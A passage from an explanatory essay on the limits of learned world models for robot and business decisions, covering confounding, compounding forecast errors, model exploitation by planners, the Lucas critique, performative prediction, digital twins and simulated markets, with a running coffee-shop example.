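Sharma and colleagues also let the policy practise from the first image of each test scene. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally became worse at the other tasks. In another experiment, they updated the world model with about 100 real attempts at each task, and the policy that practised in the updated model closed the drawer 95% of the time.

### Success in the model and success on the robot

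Researchers now use learned models to predict which robot policies will work, since testing on hardware takes time and staff. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the usual measure as the correlation between the success rates of a set of policies in the model and on the robot:

ρ = Corr(S_real, S_model)

Recent correlations are high, such as the 0.983 that *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports for six policies in 540 evaluations. However, the model in that test received each policy's sequence of actions and predicted what would follow. The policies didn't choose actions in response to the model's images, so an error in an image couldn't lead a policy to choose a wrong action.

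*ProWorld* (2026) describes a harder test, in which 12 combinations of policy and task ran entirely inside the model. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are right. The researchers fitted a straight line to their results, once for a version of the model that had trained without recordings of failures and once for a version that had trained with them. The lines give these predictions:

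| Success on the robot | Predicted, trained without failures | Predicted, trained with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 between the two versions, but the first version gave a bad policy a score more than twice as high as it should have been. A model trained mostly on successes tends to predict success. Company records may have the same bias if managers write up the projects that worked and leave out the rest.

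The errors occur when a model doesn't follow the robot's actions faithfully. For example, it may show an object rising even though the robot's fingers just missed it. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared existing models with a conventional simulator and found that they overestimated weak policies because they showed completed tasks after failed grasps. Training the model to follow the actions more faithfully cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. At that accuracy, the model can be used to reject a poor policy but not to choose between two good ones.

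Agreement also depends on which policies the researchers test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such policies because it rewards whatever the model rates highly. Zhou and colleagues describe a remedy from their earlier system, WoVR. After some practice, WoVR runs the improved policy on the real robot, records a limited number of attempts, and retrains the model on them before practice continues.

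### What the successes have in common

Physics stays the same in all these applications, so old data remain useful. A chiller may wear out and an encoder may get an update, but neither changes in response to the policy. Sensors also measure most of what matters. Google's system reads thousands of them, and the codec gives the agent statistics for every video frame before the agent makes its first choice. Feedback arrives within seconds or minutes.

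Mistakes are also tolerable because another method or a person can take over. YouTube can return to the codec's standard method, a building can return to its ordinary controls, and a driver can take the wheel. With such a fallback, it is reasonable to use a model that is usually but not always right. Retailers can likewise return to their old formula for ordering stock, which is another reason to expect the method to work there first.

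These results extend the first view beyond games, but mostly to settings where the second view already accepts it. They show that a learned model can be good enough to train a policy for the physical world from a few hundred attempts. Only the systems on the roads had to deal with others acting in their own interests, and no system here had to discover that its list of actions was missing one.

### Contact, long tasks and rare events

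Contact is hard to predict because tiny differences decide the result. A gripper two millimetres too far to the left may push a cup over instead of lifting it, though the same error would be harmless while the arm moves through empty air. Cameras also don't show force or friction. Businesses have similar thresholds. Until a loan payment is due, a forecast looks much the same whether the firm can barely repay or falls just short.

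Errors also build up over long tasks. Zhou and colleagues had their robot pack a phone, which takes about 700 steps in four stages: moving the base of the box into position, putting the phone in, turning the lid over and closing the box. When the model predicted the whole task from the start, objects drifted or disappeared, and it increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. Compounding errors would produce this pattern. If each eight-step prediction had a 1% chance of a serious mistake, a 700-step rollout would have a 41% chance of avoiding one, compared with 72% for a single 256-step stage.

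To fix this, the researchers started imagined rollouts from real recordings of the beginning of each stage and added a separate reward for completing it. Success at the whole task rose from 30% to 75%. Practice that also rewarded each stage but always began at the start of the task reached 55%. The mix of stages was just as important. When the policy practised each stage only as often as ordinary attempts reached it, the last stage got little practice and overall success fell to 20%. With equal practice on all four stages, the robot completed the last stage in 15 of the 16 attempts that reached it.

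This remedy works only if someone divides the task into stages and has real recordings of the start of each one. A firm that has opened many shops has such recordings for choosing a site, hiring staff and the first month of trading. A firm entering its first foreign market has none for the later stages, where a long forecast is least reliable. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) still lists long-horizon planning, unfamiliar situations and getting a model to estimate its own uncertainty among the open problems of robot learning.

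Rare events are the hardest of the three to fix with practice in a model. If something goes badly wrong in one attempt in 1,000, 720 recorded attempts have a 49% chance of containing no example of it. The 25,600 imagined attempts that follow won't include one either, except by accident, because the model has no data to predict it from. Waymo can use its model to simulate a tornado because people know that tornadoes exist and have filmed them. Engineers can also add a known danger to a simulator by hand, as Meta does with unusual weather and server loads, but neither method helps with a danger that nobody has thought of.

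## Whether a firm's records can show what an untried action would do

A firm's records usually leave out some of the reasons for its past decisions, so a world model trained on them can predict events accurately under the old policy and still be wrong about a new one. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that this problem disappears in many tabletop robot experiments, where the log holds everything the controller used to choose its actions.

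### Discounts that seem to drive customers away

Suppose the coffee shop now has 200 customers who subscribe to its beans. The owner senses that 100 of them might cancel and offers most of those 100 a discount.

| Customers | Stayed with a discount | Stayed without one |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Loyal | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 67 of 100 (67%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

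Customers in both groups were more likely to stay if they had a discount. But 80% of the discounts went to people who were already likely to leave, so a world model trained only on the totals would learn that discounts drive customers away. A planner using that model would stop offering discounts.

Researchers call this confounding, which means that some factor influences both the choice of action and the result. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls such a factor an unmeasured confounder if the records omit it. The shop's sandwich orders did not have this problem because demand did not depend on how many sandwiches the owner ordered.

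If the owner has noted who was at risk, the repair is simple. The model should weight the two groups by their share of all customers, not by their share of those who received a discount:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, z) P(z)

Here y is the result, a is the action, z is the group, and do(a) means that somebody sets the action regardless of the group. Giving everyone a discount would keep 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5% of customers. Giving no one a discount would keep 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. So the discount raises retention by 12.5 percentage points, although the totals seemed to show a fall of 13.

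*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot arms, sets out when recorded results can show an action's effects. Nothing outside the records may influence both the action and the result. Each action must also have had some chance of being chosen in each situation. If the owner had given a discount to every at-risk customer, the shop would have no evidence of what such customers do without one. A world model can therefore learn less from the records of a manager who follows a consistent rule than from those of an erratic manager.

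Adjustment also needs far more data as the number of facts it accounts for grows. One yes-or-no fact about each customer creates two groups to compare, but 20 such facts create more than a million. A statistical model can make estimates for the empty groups, but only by assuming that they resemble the others.

### When the reason is missing from the records

Suppose the owner never wrote down who was at risk. The shop has only the totals, and at least two explanations fit them. Customers may differ as in the table, in which case discounts help. Or all customers may be alike, and a discount offer may prompt some of them to reconsider a subscription they had forgotten about, in which case discounts do harm. Collecting more records in the same way would not show which explanation is right.

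Yu (2026) proves a general result of this kind in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. He constructs a set of two-action environments and shows that a learner with only the records, however many, must do worse than the best choice in at least one of them. Data from one informative intervention removes the shortfall. In a shop, where customers vary, that intervention would have to be a trial on many people.

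A firm may be able to use a proxy for a hidden factor, such as the number of complaints a customer has made. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) find that when a hidden factor influenced past actions, ordinary methods of learning a world model don't converge on the right answer even with more data. Their method uses proxies to correct the predicted rewards, provided the proxies contain enough information about the hidden factor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test of a related method on a simulated advertising task in which the best bid depended on a customer's hidden value. With a noisy proxy, the method kept rewards high as the confounding grew stronger, while the uncorrected policy's rewards fell. But the researchers had built a good proxy into the simulation, and a firm can't check how good its own proxies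 are without knowing the hidden factor.

The best evidence on real company data is less encouraging. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether the results of 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook could have been estimated without the randomisation. It compared users who saw an advertisement with eligible users who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. One method, double machine learning, used flexible models to predict both who saw the advertisement and who bought. The other matched users who had similar chances of seeing it.

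| Median increase caused by the advertisement | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method made the typical effect on purchases look almost five times too large. This bias is the opposite of the shop's, because Facebook shows advertisements to people who are likely to respond, while the owner gave discounts to people who were likely to leave. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook uses an auction to choose who sees an advertisement, and it doesn't keep most of the details of each auction. Newer algorithms can't recover details that nobody stored, and few firms document their decisions as thoroughly as Facebook does.

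### What an experiment can settle

The owner could toss a coin to decide which subscribers get a discount. The two groups would then have about the same mix of at-risk and loyal customers, even if no one could tell them apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12.5-point effect, the shop would need about 200 customers in each group, or about 35,000 for a one-point effect. The trial would also cost money while it runs, since some at-risk customers who would have stayed with a discount would leave without one.

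Tossing a coin does not help a firm estimate the effect of a decision it makes only once. If the café owner tossed a coin to decide whether to sign the ten-year lease next to the new offices, hunches would not bias the choice, but the owner would still see only one of the two outcomes. Records of other cafés' leases could provide a comparison, but they bring back confounding, because those cafés chose their sites for reasons that the records may leave out.

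The owner could run a stall on the site for a month before signing. This tests only part of the decision, because the owner still has to assume that people who buy from a novelty stall will keep buying from a permanent shop. That assumption may be reasonable, but it comes from the owner's understanding of customers, not from the data.

### Errors that grow with the forecast

Even without confounding, small mistakes build up over a long forecast, as they did in the model of a robot packing a phone. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a model that is 99% accurate per step has about a 60% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right.

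In practice, errors can grow more slowly or more quickly. In the coffee shop's original table, a shop that always charges the high price has a 50% chance of many regulars if it had many last week and a 10% chance if it had few. An error of 10 points in the estimated chance of many regulars this week becomes an error of 4 points next week and 1.6 the week after. Errors in the shop's cash balance accumulate instead, so a model that overestimates profit by $100 a week will be $5,000 out after 50 weeks. Errors can also grow faster over time, because one wrong prediction may lead the model to a situation it has no data on, where its next prediction is worse.

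The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits the total damage. In one common form it is

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γδR / (1 − γ)²

J(π) is the true value of a policy and Ĵ(π) is its value in the model. R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step, and γ is the discount factor. The model's error, δ, is the largest possible error in its probability for any set of next states. The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), and the error in a policy's value is at most the error in one step multiplied by roughly the square of that horizon. The horizon is squared because a longer forecast has more steps where errors can occur, and each error can affect all the steps after it.

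The shop's weekly profit ranges from $300 to $1,000, so R is $700. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-percentage-point error in the probabilities, the lemma guarantees that the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most $630. The best policy is worth only $412 more than always charging the low price, so the guarantee does not ensure that the model ranks the two correctly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to $69,300, almost the full $70,000 range of possible policy values.

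These are worst cases. If the model overestimated the chance of having many regulars by one percentage point in every week at the high price, it would overstate the value of always charging that price by only $84. But a firm that doesn't know its own dynamics can't calculate this smaller figure, so it has to rely on tests or on the general limit.

Short rollouts help because they give errors less time to build up. As in Dreamer, a learned estimate, v̂, covers everything after the k imagined steps:

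r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ + γᵏv̂

With five steps and 99% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free rollout is 95%. But at a discount factor of 0.9, the value estimate v̂ then carries 59% of its full weight, and it may be wrong too. Another remedy is to train the model on several steps at once, as MuZero does. *Model-based reinforcement learning in the era of foundation models* (Benechehab, 2026) uses such an objective to improve long-term accuracy.

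Shortening rollouts can lower performance. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained 100 models on the same records and stopped a rollout only when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in those records. Many rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps. On 12 sets of records from simulated walking and running, the average score was 80.1. When the researchers stopped rollouts earlier, as soon as the models disagreed more than they did in 90% of the recorded situations, the average fell to 22.5. The shorter rollouts relied too much on v̂, which was far too high.

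### Why planners pick the model's mistakes

A planner compares many options and picks the one with the highest predicted value, so it favours options that the model overestimates. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose 100 options are all worth nothing, and the model's error on each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the best-looking option will appear to be worth about 2.5. Searching 10,000 such options raises that overestimate to about 3.9.

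Searching still helps if the options really differ. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 will appear to be worth about 3.5 and will really be worth about 1.8 on average. When these spreads are known, a planner can correct for the exaggeration by halving its estimates. The greater danger is that some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose one option is worth exactly 1, which the owner knows from long experience, and the other 99 are untested and in fact worthless. At least one of the 99 will almost certainly look better than the known option.

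In reinforcement learning this problem is known as model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by ranking: a model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The paper proves that if an agent can vary its policy continuously, for example by changing the probability of each action, any model that does not rank all the policies correctly must rank some pair backwards. The only exception is a model or an environment in which every policy has the same value. The result also holds if the agent considers only policies close to the best. The mistake may matter little, however, because the two policies may differ in value by only a few cents.

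The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan without a serious reversal, in which one policy is truly better by more than ε but the model prefers the other by more than ε. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Suppose the coffee shop will tolerate reversals of up to $700, its full range of weekly profit, so ε is 1. If the shop's model has a one-point error, it can safely plan 11 weeks ahead. A model 10 times as accurate extends this to about 33 weeks, and one 100 times as accurate to 101. Strategy depends on long plans, so it needs far more accurate models than weekly decisions do.

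### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero plans successfully with a learned model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether that model can also be used to evaluate policies that MuZero has not yet played. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For many situations, they compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned.

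Predictions for an agent's own policy were nearly perfect one or two steps ahead, and the error grew with each further step. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of a fixed length, which in the pole task meant all 256 sequences of eight moves. In all three tasks, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. Models saved early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the pole and landing tasks. An agent can't use such a model to go straight to a much better policy, because the model's predictions for that policy are too inaccurate to identify it as better.

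In the last experiment, which tested planning itself, He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance and the learned value estimates from MuZero's search and let the program search freely in its model. Free search partly worked in the pole task, though much less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the policy in the pole and landing tasks, but by much less than it did with the true rules. It did not improve on the policy in Breakout. The researchers conclude that the guidance saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

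Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) give a more favourable account in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, though they also found that the model's predictions drift away from the real game the further ahead they go. The search averages many predictions, and in Go on a small board, overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

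Averaging cancels errors only when they are in different directions. In Pong, the model's errors were consistently in one direction, and averaging made no difference. Confounding also causes errors in a consistent direction. If a model has learned that discounts drive customers away, ten thousand imagined rollouts will all contain the same mistake.

MuZero also played more games whenever its policy changed a little and retrained its model on the results, which a firm cannot do. It never had to rely on old records alone to judge a very different policy, as the owner must when considering a kind of shop that nobody has run.

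### Penalties for uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from fixed records and can't experiment, has a standard defence against exploitation. The agent trains several models on the same records and treats their disagreement as a sign that data is scarce. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made the idea popular. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

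r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λU(s, a)

U is the estimated uncertainty and λ is its weight. MOReL instead stops a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold, so the agent plans only where the records are dense.

Suppose three models predict the shop's weekly profit. For the usual price they predict $690, $700 and $710. For a price of $15, which the shop has never charged, they predict $200, $900 and $1,600. The averages are $700 and $900, and the standard deviations are $10 and $700. Without a penalty, the agent picks the $15 price, but with any λ above about 0.29 it keeps the usual price.

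The owner can't determine the right λ from the records. Researchers commonly choose such settings by testing the finished policies in the real environment, as Ni and colleagues did with two settings of their own method. A firm that could test policies this way would not need to learn from records alone. A penalty also doesn't protect against confounding. The shop has 100 records of customers with discounts, so models trained on the totals would all predict that about 67% stay, and their agreement would look like certainty.

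The largest drawback is that the agent stays close to what the firm already does. Ni and colleagues show this with two options and records that cover only one of them, which succeeds half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent never tries the other option, however good it is. They propose instead an agent that trains on many possible models, good and bad, and learns to test the unknown option before choosing between the two. If such an agent has 100 turns and spends 10 on the test, it ends with about 46 successes when the unknown option succeeds 10% of the time and about 90 when it succeeds 90% of the time. Using only the known option would give about 50.

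That trade-off makes sense for a shop testing a price for ten weeks, but it isn't available for a ten-year lease. Caution also suits decisions about stock and weekly prices, where the best choice is usually close to the current one. Strategic decisions often involve an option far from anything in the firm's records. In those cases, a heavily penalised agent will recommend carrying on as before, whether or not the new option is good.

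The alternative is also weakest on the kind of records firms tend to have. Across 33 sets of records from simulated robots, Ni and colleagues' method was among the best on 5 of the 11 sets from poor policies, 5 of the 7 from decent policies with moderate coverage of situations, and only 3 of the 15 from decent policies with narrow coverage. A competently run firm that has done much the same thing for years probably has records of this last type.

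### Asking people to correct the model

A newer approach repairs the model instead of avoiding the situations it predicts badly. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) builds on the fact that people can often spot an impossible event even when they couldn't demonstrate the right behaviour. A judge sees two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one. If an agent in a maze reaches the exit in three steps by passing through a wall, the judge should prefer a slower route that goes around it. A judge asked to pick the more successful route might choose the one through the wall, which would worsen the agent's exploitation of the model's errors.

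Training then adjusts the model so that it assigns a higher probability to the rollout the judge preferred:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Here ℓ is the log-probability the model assigns to a whole rollout. RENEW picks its starting points mainly from situations where several models disagree, because a planner is most likely to find errors there.

In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of comparisons from random starting points raised it to 93.2%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while comparisons from random starting points made it slightly worse. Comparisons are still a poor substitute for data, because a model learning these small worlds from scratch needed about a million of them to match or beat what it could learn from 1,000 observed moves.

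In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules made every comparison, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human judges who make mistakes.

A firm would find such judges for only some errors. A manager can reject a forecast in which stock falls below zero or the number of customers doubles overnight. But nobody can tell by looking at two forecasts whether 40% or 60% of at-risk customers would stay. If the owner wrongly believes that discounts attract disloyal people, the model will learn that belief from the owner's comparisons. And if nobody has run a certain kind of shop, the owner would have no more experience of it to draw on than the model does.

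## Whether customers and rivals go on behaving as modelled

Unlike a chiller or a video codec, customers and rivals notice what a firm does and change their behaviour in response.

### A price cut that a rival matches

Suppose the coffee shop sells tins of a well-known coffee that the café across the street also stocks. Each tin costs the shop $6. At $10 it sells 100 a week and earns $400. The shop has also held a few one-week sales at $9, when it sold 150 tins and earned $450. A world model trained on these records predicts that the shop will earn more at $9, so the shop cuts its price for good. The café ignored the one-week sales, but it matches the permanent cut, and the shop now sells 110 tins a week and earns $330.

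The records were accurate, and more of them would not have helped, because the rival reacts differently to a permanent cut and the shop had never made one. To choose well, the owner needs to estimate that reaction. If the rival will respond either immediately or never, the cut pays only if the chance of a response is below 42%. If the rival is certain to respond eventually, the cut pays over a year only if the response takes more than 30 weeks.

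### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection in 1976 against the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. In his notation, such a model predicts the next state of the economy, y, from the present state and the government's policy variable, x:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here θ stands for parameters estimated from past data and ε for random shocks. Economists tried out policies by changing x and keeping θ fixed. Lucas argued that θ reflects decisions that people and firms make by forecasting what the government will do. If the government sets x by a rule with parameters λ, a new rule changes those forecasts and therefore the decisions. The true parameters are thus θ(λ), and economists can estimate them from past data only for the old rule. In one of his examples, a tax credit for investment, firms bring purchases forward if they expect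 the credit to end soon but have no reason to hurry if they expect it to last.

People respond to the whole policy π as well as to the latest action, so the dynamics T(s′ | s, a) become T(s′ | s, a, π). Zidan and colleagues point out that this breaks the usual assumption that the environment stays fixed while the agent learns.

Customers can cause the same problem even without a rival. Suppose the shop holds its $9 sale every fourth week. The model predicts a profit of $1,650 over four weeks, compared with $1,600 without a sale. But customers learn the timetable, and each one who waits for the sale costs the shop $1. If 20 customers wait in each of the three ordinary weeks, profit falls to $1,590.

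Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what constrains them, which a new policy should leave unchanged, and work out their behaviour from these. The shop could estimate its rival's costs and calculate the rival's best response, but this assumes that the rival wants profit and calculates correctly.

### Retraining until the model stops changing

A firm might instead act, record how people respond and retrain the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this works. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

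Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when a firm uses a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

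Retraining a stable model returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

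Suppose a full fridge attracts passers-by, so that daily demand for the shop's sandwiches is 50 plus half the number on display. The shop displays as many as it forecasts it will sell. For squared forecasting errors, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1, and here it is 0.5. A first forecast of 50 leads to demand of 75, a second forecast of 75 leads to demand of 87.5, and the forecasts settle at 100. If each extra sandwich on display raised demand by 1.2, the forecasts would run 50, 110, 182 and keep growing.

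Retraining can also make a model alternate between wrong forecasts. If the shop posts a forecast of whether lunchtime will be busy or quiet, and everyone avoids the times marked busy, a forecast of "busy" will produce a quiet lunchtime. The retrained model will then forecast "quiet", customers will come, and that forecast will be wrong too.

Stability does not guarantee a good result. In the price example, the loss is the negative of the shop's profit and the data are the rival's prices. Suppose the rival always matches the shop's last price, and the shop sells only 60 tins if it charges $10 while the rival charges $9.

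| Shop's price | Shop's profit, rival at $10 | Shop's profit, rival at $9 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $400 | $240 |
| $9 | $450 | $330 |

With the rival at $10, the model recommends $9. The rival matches that price, and the model retrained on the new data recommends $9 again, so this is a stable point. But a shop that expected the rival to match would compare $400 at $10 with $330 at $9, and stay at $10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the worst possible model.

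Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of loss, stable points lie close to the best model when ε is small. (Their proof assumes a continuous choice, so it doesn't cover this two-price example.) Retraining therefore suits firms whose actions change other people's behaviour only slightly. It also requires that the same model always provokes the same reaction, but a rival that learns from the last price war will react differently in the next. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews later methods, including one that slows retraining to prevent large jumps, but a firm that retrains more slowly may fall further behind its rivals.

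### What self-play solves

MuZero also faced an opponent that adapted, since it trained against itself. This works well in two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value that each player can secure on average, whatever the other does. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. A program with such a strategy doesn't need to predict its opponent. Some self-play methods provably approach such a strategy in small games, although the simplest can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back.

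The two cafés' combined profit is $800 if both charge $10, $690 if one charges $10 and the other $9, and $660 if both charge $9, so the game is not zero-sum. In a single week each café earns more at $9 whatever the other charges, so two agents practising against each other would tend to learn to charge $9. If the real rival had been content to charge $10, this practice would have led the shop to start a price war.

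Other markets have several possible outcomes, each stable once the firms reach it. Suppose two chains can each open in one of two towns, and each wants the town the other leaves free. Self-play may teach an agent to open in the northern town because its practice partner always chose the southern one, but the real rival may have learned to open in the northern town too. The problem gets harder with more firms. The agent would also need to know its rivals' true costs and aims to practise against realistic copies of them.

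### Digital twins of customers

A firm that can't safely experiment on its customers could first try a price on simulated ones, called digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person, based on that person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), led from Columbia University, is the largest public test of the method. The researchers built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins. They ran 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

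| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| None, with answers from the language model | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the answer scale, so random answers score 63%. A correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that in an earlier test, twins built from the same data reached 88% of the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects.

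A shop setting a price cares more about its customers as a group than about any one of them. For each question, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking 10 real people would be about as accurate, and a café can do that in a morning.

The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This matters because demand depends on how much customers differ in what they would pay. If half of the customers would pay up to $8 for a tin and half up to $12, raising the price from $10 to $11 loses no buyers, but a simulation in which every twin would pay up to $10 would wrongly predict losing them all.

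Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were too rational. People often choose a middle option once a seller adds a more expensive one, but the twins did not. A café that tested an extra-large cup on the twins might not learn that adding it would sell more large cups. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, though stronger models have since replaced these.

Later research has focused on whether simulated people can show the effect of a change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak correlation between how realistic simulated answers look and how accurately they predict an effect. The gap between realism and accuracy was larger for behaviour than for attitudes. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found that models trained on a pilot study could help rank participants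 but could not provide the size of the effect. Their simulated effects tended to copy those in the pilot.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, report that simulated people recovered the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments. They recommend using simulations to choose which experiments to run on people. Knowing the direction isn't enough to decide on the price cut, though. It is easy to predict that the shop will sell more at $9, but it has to sell at least 134 tins to earn more than it does at $10. Digital twins may still be useful for choosing which of 50 slogans to test in a real trial, although *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cautions that little is known about how they perform in real marketing.

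### Simulated financial markets

Financial exchanges record every order, which gives a world model far more data about people's reactions than a shop could collect. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a market simulator built at Microsoft. A neural network generates orders one at a time, and a program matches buyers with sellers under the exchange's rules. Users can insert their own orders and see how the simulated traders respond.

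In real markets, the average response to a large trade follows a fairly regular pattern:

I = Yσ(Q / V)^β, with β ≈ 0.5

A trade moves the price by roughly I = Yσ(Q/V)^β, where σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the size of the trade, V is the day's total volume and Y is a constant of about 0.5. Because β is also about 0.5, a trade four times as large moves the price about twice as far. Researchers have found this square-root law in shares, futures and currencies.

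Li and colleagues report that trades in MarS followed it too. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to buy a large quantity of stock within five minutes. At first the agent paid 0.06% more than a standard method that spreads its orders over time, but by the end of training it paid 0.02% to 0.06% less. Both methods traded only in the simulator, so this doesn't show that the agent would save money on a real exchange.

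Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested how five other learned simulators react to trades. They split a large trade into 100 small orders and inserted them into simulated trading in five US stocks. In control runs, the orders went through but the neural network was not shown them. The price moved at least three times as far when the network was shown the orders. The networks had therefore learned to react to trades, even though they were trained only to predict the next item in a stream of orders.

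The simulated price reactions differed from real ones in size and shape. The exponent β ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, so a trade four times as large would move the price 2.4 to 5.4 times as far. For the chipmaker AMD, the constant Y was 4 to 17 times its real value. Real prices also reverse a third to a half of their movement after a large trade ends, but the simulated prices showed no credible recovery. An agent trained in such a simulator would have little reason to pause between orders, although pausing can save money in a real market.

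The simulators that best resembled past trading did not reliably react the most realistically. *TradeFM* (2026), a model trained on billions of US share transactions, reproduces well-known statistical patterns in returns, but that alone is weak evidence that it would respond correctly to a new trader.

### Adding beliefs and intentions to the model

The same action can come from different intentions. If the rival café cuts its price to clear old stock, it will probably raise it again, but if it wants to drive the shop out of business, it may cut further. A model that tracks only prices can't distinguish these cases.

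*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives three reasons why social settings are harder to model than physical ones. People can't observe each other's thoughts, their beliefs about a situation change the situation, and shared norms partly determine what happens next. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) reviews models that represent people's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions. A proposal in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would pair a learned dynamics model with a separate model of other agents, so that an agent could simulate the others' responses before acting.

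Existing systems work with much simpler intentions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to infer what a partner is about to do in the cooking game Overcooked, such as fetch an onion. The network chooses from a list of intentions that the researchers wrote, and the game supplies the right answers during training. The shop has no such list for its rival and may never learn the right answers. An Overcooked partner also has no reason to hide its plans.

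### Eight AI-run firms in one market

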